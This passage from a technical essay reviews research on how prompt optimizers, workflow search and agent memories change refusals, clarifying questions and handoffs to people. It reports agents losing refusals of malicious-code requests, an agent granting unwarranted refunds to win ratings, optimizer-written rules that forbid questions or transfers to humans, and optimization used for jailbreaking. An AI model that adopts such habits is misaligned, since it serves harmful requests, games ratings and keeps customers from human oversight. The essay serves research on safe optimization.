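Adding a few tasks that call for a question may not be enough either. With *n* such tasks alongside the 90 ordinary ones, and full credit for every right question, A scores 64.8 + *n* and B scores 69.3 + 0.3*n*, so A scores higher only if there are at least seven. If the shop draws 100 tickets at random and only five are ambiguous, the optimizer will still tend to choose B, the prompt under which the model never asks. To prevent this, the shop would have to add ambiguous tickets deliberately or give them extra weight.

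Ordinary data cleaning makes such a shortage more likely. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a test limited to questions with a single indisputable answer. Questions were dropped if two people's answers disagreed. That makes sense for a test of factual knowledge, but if the shop cleaned its tickets the same way, it would throw out the lamp ticket and every other request that two employees could read differently.

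The score's effect on refusals also depends on the dev set. If the dev set contains no harmful requests, a prompt that tells the agent never to decline loses no points for that instruction, even if the metric gives credit for good refusals.

### Scores that favour deferring too much

A developer who doesn't want to punish deferrals might measure success only on the tasks the agent attempts. Prompt A then scores 64.8 out of 81, or 80%, against B's 72.3%, so the optimizer picks A. But a third prompt that attempts only the 40 easiest tasks and gets 38 right would score 95%, so the optimizer would pick it over A even though it leaves the other 60 customers waiting for an answer.

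When the metric is the success rate on attempted tasks, another attempt raises the score only if it is more likely to succeed than the prompt's current average. Once a prompt reaches 80%, attempting a task that the agent has a 75% chance of solving lowers the average. The threshold therefore rises as the prompt improves, and the search favours prompts that defer on all hard tasks.

Wei and colleagues call this measure "correct given attempted" and report it alongside the share of all questions answered correctly. Among the models they tested in 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9%. But of the questions each model attempted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 44.5% right and GPT-4o about 38%. Claude declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%.

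To get a single number, Wei and colleagues combine the two measures into an F-score, their harmonic mean. If a model attempts *a* of *N* questions and gets *k* right, the F-score is

$$F = \frac{2k}{N + a}$$

One more attempt raises the F-score if its chance of success exceeds *k*/(*N* + *a*), which is half the current F-score. The threshold therefore never exceeds 50%, and it is much lower for a weak model. A model with an F-score of 30% gains from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right. In the 100-task example, the F-score is 71.6% for A and 72.3% for B, so the prompt that never asks scores slightly higher. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can reward guessing and say that a fixed penalty for errors would fix this.

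Rewarding every deferral can also make an agent defer too often. If each deferral scores 0.85, a prompt that defers on all 100 tasks scores 85. Prompt A scores only 81 because it succeeds on 80% of the tasks it attempts, so it would score higher by deferring on those too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports this trade-off in trained models, which abstained more and answered fewer questions correctly as the reward for abstaining rose.

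Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how well the payoff comparison predicts the result of training. They used reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, and gave the model a choice between a reply with a guaranteed reward and an attempt rewarded only if it succeeded. In one of their seven set-ups, the guaranteed reply was "I don't know" on a grade-school maths problem. No run in which attempts had the higher expected reward at the start ended with the model choosing the guaranteed reply 80% of the time or more. Some runs in which attempts started with a slightly lower expected reward also stayed below 80%, because training raised the model's success rate quickly enough to make attempts worthwhile. An optimized prompt could have a similar effect if it makes the agent better at the task, because *p* rises and deferring may no longer be worthwhile in cases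 where it was under the seed prompt.

### When nobody can reply

The analysis so far assumes that a question ends the task. In a live conversation, the customer replies and the agent carries on. Let *q* be the chance that the agent finishes correctly after a reply. Asking then has a higher expected score than guessing whenever *q* is greater than *p*, whatever the penalty, even if the metric gives no credit for the question itself.

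A simulated customer who answers every question can reverse the result of the 100-task example, even though completion is scored the same way. Suppose the agent solves 8 of the 10 ambiguous tasks after getting answers. On the 9 ordinary tasks, the replies add no information, so it solves 4.5, the same as if it hadn't asked. Prompt A's total then rises from 64.8 to 77.3, above B's 72.3. If the shop instead runs the search on old tickets, with nobody to reply, *q* is zero and every question counts as a failure, even a sensible one.

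With a simulated customer, A's 9 needless questions no longer lower its score unless the metric also counts turns or time. In *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks and lets agents ask a simulated user for it, GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to in 38% of the runs where it asked anything. Google's Gemini models tended to ask too little, in 31% of such runs. Even when the user was instructed to supply the missing details, agents succeeded less often than they did with complete instructions. The value of *q* depends on how well the agent asks, and a poor question may score lower than a lucky guess.

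Developers can also end the run when the agent asks a question and grade only whether asking was the right way to end it. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks involving digital ownership tokens, does this. Only 13 tasks call for a question, but they supply a third of the main score, so each is worth more than two and a half points out of 100. Human reviewers each accepted 12 of the 13 labels and were each unsure about a different one. An optimizer tuned on such a set could gain or lose several points because of a couple of disputed labels.

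A simulated customer helps less with refusals and handoffs. A transfer to the fraud team normally ends the agent's part in the task, so the metric has to count the transfer as correct.

### If the cost of an error is unknown

A penalty puts a number on how bad an error is, and developers often don't have that number. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that such costs are usually unknown in practice, and Wei and colleagues call the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary". Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper calls a penalty based on real-world harm impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the people using it. Their 2026 article, for example, contrasts a made-up meaning for an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift.

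But leaving out the penalty for wrong actions is still a choice about how bad they are compared with asking. A completion score gives the same score to cancelling the wrong order as to asking which order to cancel, and few shops would choose to treat those two outcomes as equal.

A rough estimate of the penalty is often enough. In the 100-task example, the choice between A and B changes at a penalty of 0.65. A shop that thinks a wrong cancellation does at least as much harm as a correct one does good can rule out B without settling on an exact penalty. It can also score the candidates at several penalties and see where the winner changes.

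Some developers could calculate *w* from their accounts. Suppose that handling a ticket costs the shop $6 in staff time, and that a wrong action costs $18, made up of $6 in staff time to fix it and $12 in compensation. Compared with handing the ticket over, a correct action saves $6 and a wrong one loses $12, so *w* is 2 and the agent should act only when its chance of being right is above two-thirds. The metric can also use a different penalty for each task, with a higher one for refunds than for questions about opening hours.

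The objection is stronger for errors that are rare and severe. If an agent sends one customer's details to another once in a thousand tickets, a dev set of 100 tickets will probably contain no such case, so even a huge penalty wouldn't change the scores.

Instead of setting penalties for errors and rejections, a developer can fix the share of cases that the machine may reject and minimize errors among the rest, as Chow's 1957 paper proposed. The 2018 paper also limits rejection rates, an early form of the constrained objectives that some optimizers now use.

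Kalai and colleagues would instead write the threshold into each question's instructions. Every model then gets the same rule, so the comparison is fair even if the threshold is "somewhat arbitrary or even random". This suits a public benchmark better than a shop because, as the 2026 article acknowledges, customers rarely say how certain they want the agent to be. It also works only if the model follows the rule. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 and 9, the four leading models generally abstained more at higher thresholds, but all of them would have scored better by never answering.

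Smaller models responded even less to the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

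## How far do refusals fall when only performance is scored?

How far refusals fall depends on the metric, and the evidence is limited. In the most direct test, optimizing a prompt for one ordinary quality score slightly reduced the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled, while optimizing it for another raised that share from 8% to as much as 27%. Refusals fell most in related systems, which tune an agent's workflow or store memories of its past work. Those agents' refusal rates on requests for malicious code dropped by 31 to 45 percentage points.

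### Three ways to grade a reply

In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ran TextGrad on HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. They used 100 requests for the search and kept 300 for testing. GPT-4.1 answered the requests and rewrote the prompt, which began as "You are a helpful assistant." The search ran for 50 steps of ten requests each. At every step, they used a classifier and some fixed rules to count how many of the test requests drew a harmful reply.

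Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues repeated the search with three metrics that a developer might choose to make a chatbot more useful. Two were the helpfulness and correctness scores from one reward model, a model trained to grade replies. The third, used as a purer measure of helpfulness, came from a smaller reward model built by another research group.

| Metric | Harmful replies at the start | Highest rate in 50 steps | Reported change |
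|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −2 points |
| Correctness | 8% | 27% | +18 points |
| Separate helpfulness model | 8% | 24% | +16 points |

Under the helpfulness metric, the optimizer responded to its first batch of harmful requests by rewriting the prompt to put safety first, even though its own instructions mentioned only helpfulness. The average helpfulness score still rose from 0.55 to 0.61.

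Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues think the difference arises because the helpfulness mark already includes a judgement about harm, so a polite refusal of a dangerous request can score well. The other two metrics measure usefulness more narrowly. A refusal's payoff *d*, from the previous section, is fairly high under the helpfulness mark and lower under correctness, probably because a refusal contains little that a grader could call correct.

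It is plausible that harmful replies rose because correctness is less tied to safety, but the experiment doesn't test this directly. A direct test would use each metric to score a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, then compare the scores. Without that test, the main evidence for the explanation is the same rise in harmful replies that it is meant to explain.

Harmful replies rose under two metrics and fell under the third. GPT-4.1 rewrote the same starting prompt in all three searches, so neither its writing habits nor rewriting itself can explain the difference. A developer could also unknowingly switch from a metric that lowers harmful replies to one that raises them, because helpfulness and correctness are two outputs of a single reward model and neither has safety in its name.

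### How much the HarmBench figures show

The 24% and 27% figures describe the worst prompt in each search. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues chose this measure because there is no standard number of steps, and a developer might stop at any step. But a developer would normally keep the prompt with the best score, which may not be the one with the most harmful replies.

Picking the highest of 50 measurements also exaggerates any rise. If all 50 prompts had a true rate of 8%, the highest of 50 independent measurements, each on 300 requests, would be about 12% by chance. The observed peaks are twice that, so measurement noise can't account for them. However, there is only one figure per metric, and a second search with the same metric might produce a different one.

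Using the maximum makes the result for the helpfulness metric stronger, because if the highest rate was 5%, all 50 rewritten prompts produced fewer harmful replies than the seed prompt did.

The rate of harmful replies rose and fell from step to step. It went up in 59% of steps under correctness scoring and 55% under the separate helpfulness model, compared with 49% under the helpfulness mark. The number of steps a developer runs could therefore make a large difference to the final rate.

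A bigger limitation is that the search used only harmful requests. An online shop's dev set would contain few or none, which could change the result in either direction. The metric would rarely, if ever, penalize appropriate refusals, so the pressure against refusing would be weaker. But the optimizer would also be less likely to write the safety rule that it wrote after its first harmful batch. The reassuring result under the helpfulness metric may depend on training data that most developers don't have.

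Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues focused mainly on attacks and found that tampering with the feedback can raise the rate of harmful replies much further, by up to 48 points. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) shows that people can also use an optimizer to produce harmful output deliberately.

### A workflow tuned on programming exercises

Refusals fell most in agents that had not been optimized on harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through practice. In three of their experiments, the model's weights stayed fixed and only the material around the model changed. They tested each agent before and after these changes on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code such as viruses and ransomware. GPT-4o graded each reply from 0 to 10, and only a 0, given for clearly declining and writing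 no code, counted as a refusal.

| What changed | Task model | Refusals | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (AFlow) | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |
| Memory (AgentNet) | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3% → 11.9% | 53.1% → 75.0% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |

A workflow is the sequence of model calls an agent makes, together with the code that connects them. AFlow searches for better workflows by trying variations and spending more effort on those that have scored well. Shao and colleagues started AFlow from a single call that writes an answer and ran it for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Every exercise has a solution, so refusing can only lose points on this dev set. The best workflow raised accuracy from 81.6% to 93.3%.

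That workflow, which looks harmless, asks the model for three separate solutions and then picks the most consistent one. Shao and colleagues traced the loss of safety to this final step, which tended to favour more detailed code. In their example, one candidate program only printed a message instead of making the harmful connection, and another made the connection. The final step selected the second program.

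This accounts for harmful code becoming more complete, but the fall in refusals needs a further step. Suppose each of the three attempts refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the final step prefers any code to a refusal. The agent then refuses only when all three attempts do:

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That is 4.8% of requests, close to the 5.6% the researchers measured. The match may be partly luck. They ran the model with little randomness, so three attempts at the same request would often agree, and more refusals should have remained. Any changes to the wording of the workflow's instructions could account for the rest of the drop.

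Prompt optimizers usually let the task model answer once, so no final step can discard a refusal. AFlow's workflow, however, selects among answers every time someone uses the agent. The closest parallel in prompt optimizers is BootstrapFewShot with retries, which selects only during the search.

### Memories of finished work

Memory systems come closer to prompt optimization because they add text to the prompt. AgentNet saves an agent's past runs, successful and failed, and inserts relevant ones when a new task arrives. With memories of HumanEval exercises, Qwen2.5-72B refused 19 of the 160 malicious requests, down from 74.

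SE-Agent condenses past runs into general strategies. Shao and colleagues had it practise for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and the number it solved rose from 23 to 30. They then added its strategies and memories to the prompt for the malicious requests. Qwen3-Coder, which had refused almost all of these requests at the start, went from 159 refusals to 87.

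The agent refused 72 fewer requests, but successful attacks rose by only 32, from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases it neither refused nor succeeded. Some of these could be attempts that produced irrelevant or incomplete code, since the judge's scale has grades for both. Counting only successful attacks would therefore miss more than half of the change in the agent's willingness to try.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the prompts before and after differ in several ways. The first prompt was a single sentence, "You are a helpful Coding Assistant." The second added long sections of strategies and memories, and a suggestion to use them for the current task. Refusals might have fallen because of what the memories contained, the much longer prompt, or the added suggestion.

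Refusal rates varied with the set-up even before any optimization. Qwen2.5-72B refused 36.3% of the requests in AFlow's starting set-up and 46.3% in AgentNet's. That ten-point gap is about a third of the fall that the researchers attribute to AFlow's search.

### A refund that became a habit

Shao and colleagues offer three hypotheses for the loss of safety. Safety training may be shallow and easy to override, agents may rely too much on their own past experience, and repeated feedback on task success may strengthen a tendency to pursue the goal regardless of the consequences. A customer-service experiment illustrates how the second and third might work.

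In a 100-round simulation, one model played both the customers and a service agent that kept a memory of its ratings. The agent behaved acceptably for about the first 50 rounds, but its safety collapsed around round 60. According to the logs, it had received a high rating shortly before, after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. GEPA's reflecting model could make a similar mistake with the lamp ticket by turning one lucky outcome into a rule for everyone.

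A more controlled version used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each agent received records of three successful and three failed earlier cases, then a new request. In one case a customer asked only "What is your exchange policy?" and the agent issued a refund, because refunds had the best history of satisfying customers. In one run, the judge found that GPT-5 acted unsuitably in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. Without the records, none of the seven models tested acted unsuitably.

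The researchers wrote those records themselves and made the harmful shortcut look successful, so the results show what models do with a misleading history, but not how often real feedback would produce one. The shop's risk is greatest if its metric is customer satisfaction, because customers seldom give a refusal the highest rating, even when it is justified.

### Adding a warning

Shao and colleagues tried to restore the lost refusals with small wording changes. For SE-Agent, they told the model that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently, and they also describe adding warnings about safety in code. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 20 of the 72 that had been lost, and successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%.

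The warning didn't hurt performance on ordinary work, as the agent still solved 60% of the software bugs. That is encouraging for a developer who adds it by hand, but it also means a prompt gets the same performance score with or without the warning. An optimizer could therefore drop the warning during a rewrite without lowering the prompt's score.

Adding a line that told AFlow's final step to avoid unsafe solutions raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%, recovering 12 of the 49 refusals the workflow had lost. Successful attacks fell from 83.1% to 77.5%. The limited effect makes sense if the final step can only choose among the three candidates, because it has no safe option when all three contain harmful code.

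In the customer-service and similar cases, the advice to treat memories as reference material lowered the average rate of unsuitable actions from 71.8% to 51.4%. Shao and colleagues call their workflow fix "patch-style" because someone must first notice the problem and find the step responsible. A developer who tests an optimized agent only on the tasks it was optimized for would have no chance to notice the problem.

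### Longer prompts or different content?

A separate study of memory controls for length, which SE-Agent's test did not. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories of harmless web or household tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. With a fixed store of memories, the rate of harmful compliance rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a test of web-browsing agents, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o, from 48% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's six-point rise would mean little alone, but it is in the same direction as the other 20 comparisons.

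They then ran a version in which the memories kept growing as the agent worked. To test the effect of prompt length, they replaced the memories with enough descriptive detail in the system instructions to make the prompt just as long.

| BrowserART, harmful compliance | No memories | With memories | Padded to the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
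| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Padding the prompt had almost no effect, so most of the rise comes from something about the memories other than their length. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to an "execution bias", because memories of harmless tasks describe how to proceed and finish but not when to stop. Giving GPT-4o more of these memories at once made it less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

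The padding differed from the memories in content, kind of text and position. The researchers added it to the system instructions, while the memories sat in a separate part of the prompt. A closer match would be memories of equal length and format in which the agent sometimes stops to check or declines. The researchers tested something similar by including memories of refusals. Harmful compliance then rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

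Some of the rise came from correctly formatted output rather than fewer refusals. The researchers examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and sorted them by cause. On the household benchmark, 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model, involved agents that had failed at the harmful task only because their output was badly formatted, until the memories showed them how to write a valid command. On BrowserART, formatting explained at most 17% of cases for any model.

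Learned material can also carry harm from one task to another. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a coding agent that saved an unsafe procedure from a malicious task and later used it in a harmless one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues mainly studied a different case, in which every memory came from harmless work.

### Two tests of prompt text on newer models

There is less evidence on prompts themselves. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, had one model repeatedly propose changes to a safety prompt and the filters around it, then tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5, scoring both safety and usefulness. They kept a change only if harmful replies did not increase on the dev set, refusals of harmless requests stayed within two points of the earlier rate, and at least one of the two improved. Both changes they kept were sentences meant to reduce over-refusal. One told the model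 not to refuse on general legal grounds if a request fell outside a list of harms.

When the team moved the finished prompt to GPT-5.3-Codex, the model fulfilled 8 of 75 harmful requests, up from 4 with the hand-written seed prompt and 1 with no safety prompt. It had refused none of the harmless requests to begin with, so the new sentences had no over-refusal to fix. Khan and colleagues conclude that such sentences "behave as permissions".

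The numbers are too small to establish this, and the difference between no safety prompt and the final version was not statistically significant. When the team removed or reworded similar sentences in a later round with four models, the rate of unsafe replies did not change significantly, but refusals of harmless tasks rose by 4 to 28 points. The experiment still suggests that checking an optimized prompt on one model may not be enough when the prompt is moved to another. It can't show what happens when a developer scores only performance.

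*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) reports safety scores for prompts from several optimizers on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The scores were 0.573 for OPRO, 0.641 for MIPROv2, 0.669 for GEPA and 0.747 for TextGrad. Each score averages how well an agent refuses unsafe requests and how well it complies with harmless ones, so an agent that complies with everything gets 0.5, as does one that refuses everything. A low score could therefore come from too many refusals as easily as from too few, and these scores alone don't show that the optimizers reduced refusals.

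The same study compares its method, which optimizes safety along with accuracy and cost, with a system that optimizes accuracy alone. Its method scored 0.781 on safety, and the accuracy-only system scored 0.569. However, in the safety tests the accuracy-only system ran a program that people had prepared in advance, without any search, so the gap doesn't show how searching for accuracy affects refusals.

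### From memories to optimized prompts

The memory experiments are most relevant to optimizers that add examples, such as BootstrapFewShot, because its records of successful runs resemble AgentNet's memories. If memories of harmless work can make an agent less likely to refuse, a prompt full of examples of completed orders might too. GEPA's written rules are more like SE-Agent's strategies, since both condense many runs into general advice.

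Prompt optimizers may reduce refusals either less or more than memory systems do. A memory system usually looks up the past runs most similar to the current task, so a harmful request may bring up detailed instructions for something close to it. An optimized prompt is the same for every request and may contain nothing relevant to a harmful one. But an optimizer also compares whole prompts and keeps the highest scorer, which the memory systems in these tests did not do, and this selection can remove an explicit rule about refusing.

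The experiments also cover a case that the HarmBench test left out, because its search used only harmful requests. The coding agents that Shao and colleagues tested, and the web and household agents that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested, became more likely to carry out harmful requests after practising on ordinary work. Refusals may therefore fall even when the dev set contains no harmful requests, though no one has measured the size of the effect for a prompt optimized on such a set.

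### What a controlled test would compare

Measuring it would take four versions of the same agent's prompt:

- the seed prompt;
- the seed prompt padded with neutral text to the length of the optimized one;
- a prompt that the same model rewrote the same number of times, with a random choice of which edits to keep;
- the prompt that an optimizer returns when it scores only completed tasks.

The padded prompt would show any effect of length. The randomly edited prompt matters more, because a language model that rewrites instructions may put more emphasis on helping, regardless of the scores. If random edits reduced refusals as much as edits chosen by score, the rewriting would be the cause, and a better metric might not help. If edits chosen by score reduced refusals further, the difference would measure the metric's effect.

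The search should use ordinary tasks, with harmful requests kept for the final test. That test should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, because an agent that refuses less often may only have stopped refusing these. The 40 unsuccessful programs from SE-Agent show why graders should record refusals separately from failed attempts. The final test should use the prompt that the optimizer returns.

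Each version that involves rewriting would need several searches, because two searches with the same metric can produce different prompts. The number of test requests is less of an obstacle, since with 300 harmful requests, a fall in refusals from 92% to 85% would be hard to explain by chance.

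## What happens to clarifying questions and handoffs to people?

Optimizers have written rules against clarifying questions and handoffs to people, but the studies that print these rules did not count how often agents asked or transferred before and after optimization. The indirect evidence on questions depends on whether anyone can answer them. Banning questions does not lower the score when nobody can reply, but when a simulated user can, questions raise success considerably, so even optimizing for success alone favors keeping them. In the experiment closest to a direct test, an optimizer that scored only success limited questions but did not forbid them.

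### Where the rule against transfers came from

GEPA started its search from the prompt "Solve the task." and wrote τ³-bench instructions for GPT-6-Luna. Point nine of those instructions discourages transferring a customer to a person just because the model is uncertain or the customer asks for one.

Part of the rule probably restates the benchmark's policies, since it refers to a "prescribed transfer sequence", a phrase GEPA is unlikely to have produced unless the task materials described such a sequence. SkillOpt, another optimizer that Zhou and colleagues started from the same three words, produced a similar rule for troubleshooting that allows escalation only when the applicable fixes run out or a documented rule requires it. Unlike GEPA's rule, SkillOpt's doesn't mention uncertainty or a customer's request for a person.

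Not all of GEPA's other points discourage deferring. Point six has the agent describe each database change before making it and, where policy requires it, get the customer's explicit confirmation.

The scoring gives an optimizer some reason to discourage transfers, but a rule against them can help on tasks the agent is able to finish and hurt on tasks where it should change nothing. The airline tasks of τ²-bench, like those of τ-bench, require the database to end in exactly the right state. If a customer is entitled to a flight change and the agent transfers the call, the change never happens and the run fails. But a transfer also leaves the database untouched, which is correct when the customer isn't entitled to anything. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes one such task, in which a customer wants to cancel a reservation and the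 agent should refuse. An agent that transferred this customer straight away would leave the database as required.

### A gain of two tasks

GEPA never tested point nine separately. Its final prompt was a single rewrite of the seed, so the optimizer accepted all ten points together. On the 30 dev tasks, the rewrite solved two more than the seed. On 75 fresh tasks, each prompt scored 68.0% in a single run.

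A gain of two tasks can easily come from luck. Zhou and colleagues simulated searches in which every candidate was a copy of the seed. They estimated each task's chance of success from the agent's runs, drew random results for the copies, and applied GEPA's selection rule. The optimizer would have reported a gain of at least two tasks in 74% of these searches.

The size of this effect follows from how much scores vary. A task that the agent solves with probability *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total, so tasks that it always or never solves add nothing. Zhou and colleagues describe how *p* varies across tasks with a beta distribution, a standard curve for probabilities with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The average contribution of a task is then

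$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = \frac{ab}{(a+b)(a+b+1)}$$

For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on τ³-bench, the estimates are *a* = 0.55 and *b* = 0.19, which give an average variance of about 0.081 per task. The score over 30 tasks therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.6 tasks. GEPA scored seven candidates in this run, and the best of seven identical prompts would score, on average, about two tasks above their true level.

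A low starting score inflates the gain further. In the DeepSeek runs, GEPA and SkillOpt measured progress from the seed's worst result on the dev set, although other runs of the same seed had solved one to five more tasks. The two optimizers' reported gains on τ³-bench were four and five tasks, but when Zhou and colleagues simulated a randomly drawn starting score rather than the worst one, chance produced gains that large only 2% to 17% of the time. A developer who averages several runs of the seed before starting would therefore avoid much of the problem.

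Results on fresh tasks are better evidence than either simulation. GEPA also wrote prompts for τ³-bench from a longer, hand-written seed, and these did no better than the seed itself:

| Task model and seed | Seed | GEPA's prompt | Gap between the seed's best and worst runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hand-written seed | 76.4% | 75.6% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-6-Luna, hand-written seed | 69.3% | 65.3% | 8.0 points |
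| GPT-6-Luna, "Solve the task." | 68.0% | 68.0% | 2.7 points |

The first two rows average three runs, and the transfer rule comes from the prompt in the third. In every row, the difference between the two prompts is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same seed.

So GEPA's decision to keep point nine is weak evidence that the rule raised the score. A language model wrote the rule after reading logs, and GEPA may have kept it because of a lucky dev score. In the shop example, by contrast, the pick-the-latest prompt won because its guesses earned points. Lucky wins also need a different remedy, such as requiring each win to repeat on a second run of the dev set. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the share of unchanged candidates accepted on τ³-bench from 41% to 17%. The stricter rule would also reject almost half of the prompts that truly solve two more tasks.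 And it would not filter out a rule that keeps customers from reaching a human without lowering the score, if that rule arrives in a prompt that is better for other reasons.

### A ban that came with the tasks

GEPA's "Do not ask clarifying questions" seems to have arisen that way. The prompt containing it raised GPT-6-Luna's success on AutomationBench from 25.0% to 44.4%, averaged over three runs on 120 fresh tasks, but the ban on questions probably contributed nothing to that gain. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of such prompts to rules about checking saved changes and making changes one at a time, because simultaneous changes in this benchmark can overwrite each other.

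Suppressing clarifying questions can't lower an agent's score on *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026). Every task consists of one instruction, after which the agent works alone until it finishes. Nobody can reply to a question, so asking one only uses up one of the agent's 50 steps. The grader checks only the final state of the simulated applications, such as whether the right email is in the sent folder, and gives no partial credit.

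GEPA may have copied the ban from an existing prompt. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which examines whether agents can write training data for other models, reproduces a prompt for a "workflow automation agent" that contains the ban almost word for word. That prompt also allows about 50 turns, which is AutomationBench's limit, and tells the agent not to list items it skipped or rejected, a rule that also appears in GEPA's text. Both texts most likely draw on a prompt supplied with the AutomationBench tasks, which GEPA's reflecting model could read in the logs. If so, a person wrote the ban for a setting without users, and GEPA copied it into a general procedure.

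The prompt in *AutoDataBench* also tells the agent to "make reasonable assumptions when needed". GEPA's instructions leave this out and forbid consequential actions that "require unavailable information". An agent that followed both of GEPA's rules would stop when it lacked an important detail. Stopping is safer than guessing, but in a live conversation the customer would get neither an answer nor a question.

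Zhou and colleagues didn't try this prompt on tasks where a user could reply. τ³-bench has such tasks, and agents already lose points on them by not asking. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) introduced its banking tasks, on which the best agent succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Roughly 23% of the failures the researchers analysed involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. In one example, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus without naming a type of account, and many agents assume credit cards and recommend several. This category includes both poor searches and missing questions, so it isn't clear how many of these failures a question would have prevented. The benchmark protects abstention less, since only two of its 97 tasks check whether the agent avoids inventing an answer when the information doesn't exist.

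### What an answered question is worth

Two studies removed information from tasks and measured how much agents' success rates recovered when they could ask questions. *LHAW* took tasks from three benchmarks, deleted one or two details from each task and ran trials to see whether the deletions mattered. It kept 285 altered tasks. A simulated user could see the original task but answered only questions about the deleted details. An agent passed if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

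These are the results on 100 altered tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on their use of software tools:

| Model | Runs with a question | Passed without asking | Passed with asking allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

With complete instructions, these models had passed 87% to 100% of the original tasks. The study's design partly explains the drop, because the researchers selected tasks that at least three of the models could do and filled half of the altered set with versions that agents consistently failed. The recovery of 21 to 32 points is more informative because it comes from comparing the same altered tasks with and without a user to ask.

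Clarifying questions helped much less in other settings. On office tasks in a simulated company, they added only 4 to 7 points. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, though it had started higher, at 79%. The benefit also depended on what information was missing. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 41 points from asking when a constraint, such as a spending limit, was missing. When only background context was missing, it passed 92% of the tasks without asking, and asking added nothing.

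The same study tested short hand-written notes about asking questions. One told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, and that it should make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Across 300 runs, its questions fell from 186 to 124, and the increase in the share of intermediate checks it passed thanks to asking fell from 23.3 points to 16.7. A different note, which described a user waiting to answer, raised the number of questions to 266 but the benefit only to 25.6 points. By that measure, the average benefit lost per dropped question was three to four times the benefit gained per added question.

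This comes closest to directly testing an instruction that discourages questions. When a user was available, the note about a busy user lowered performance, so an optimizer that scored prompts on those checks would have rejected it.

The second study concerns the quality of questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewrote software bug reports to leave out details such as error messages or the steps that trigger the bug. This cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. For 250 of the rewritten reports, a separate model read the report and asked a simulated user questions before the coding agent began.

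| Who asks | Average number of questions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model led GPT-5 by only three bug reports, so it is better to call them equal. But it needed about 40% fewer questions, and 26% of its questions were about error information, the kind most closely associated with success, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

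As the number of questions rose, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of them. A question about the order in which the software's internal components run may be relevant, but someone reporting a bug is unlikely to know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained a version without rewarding it for asking answerable questions. It asked 2.5 questions per report and reached a success rate of only 24.4%, barely better than asking none.

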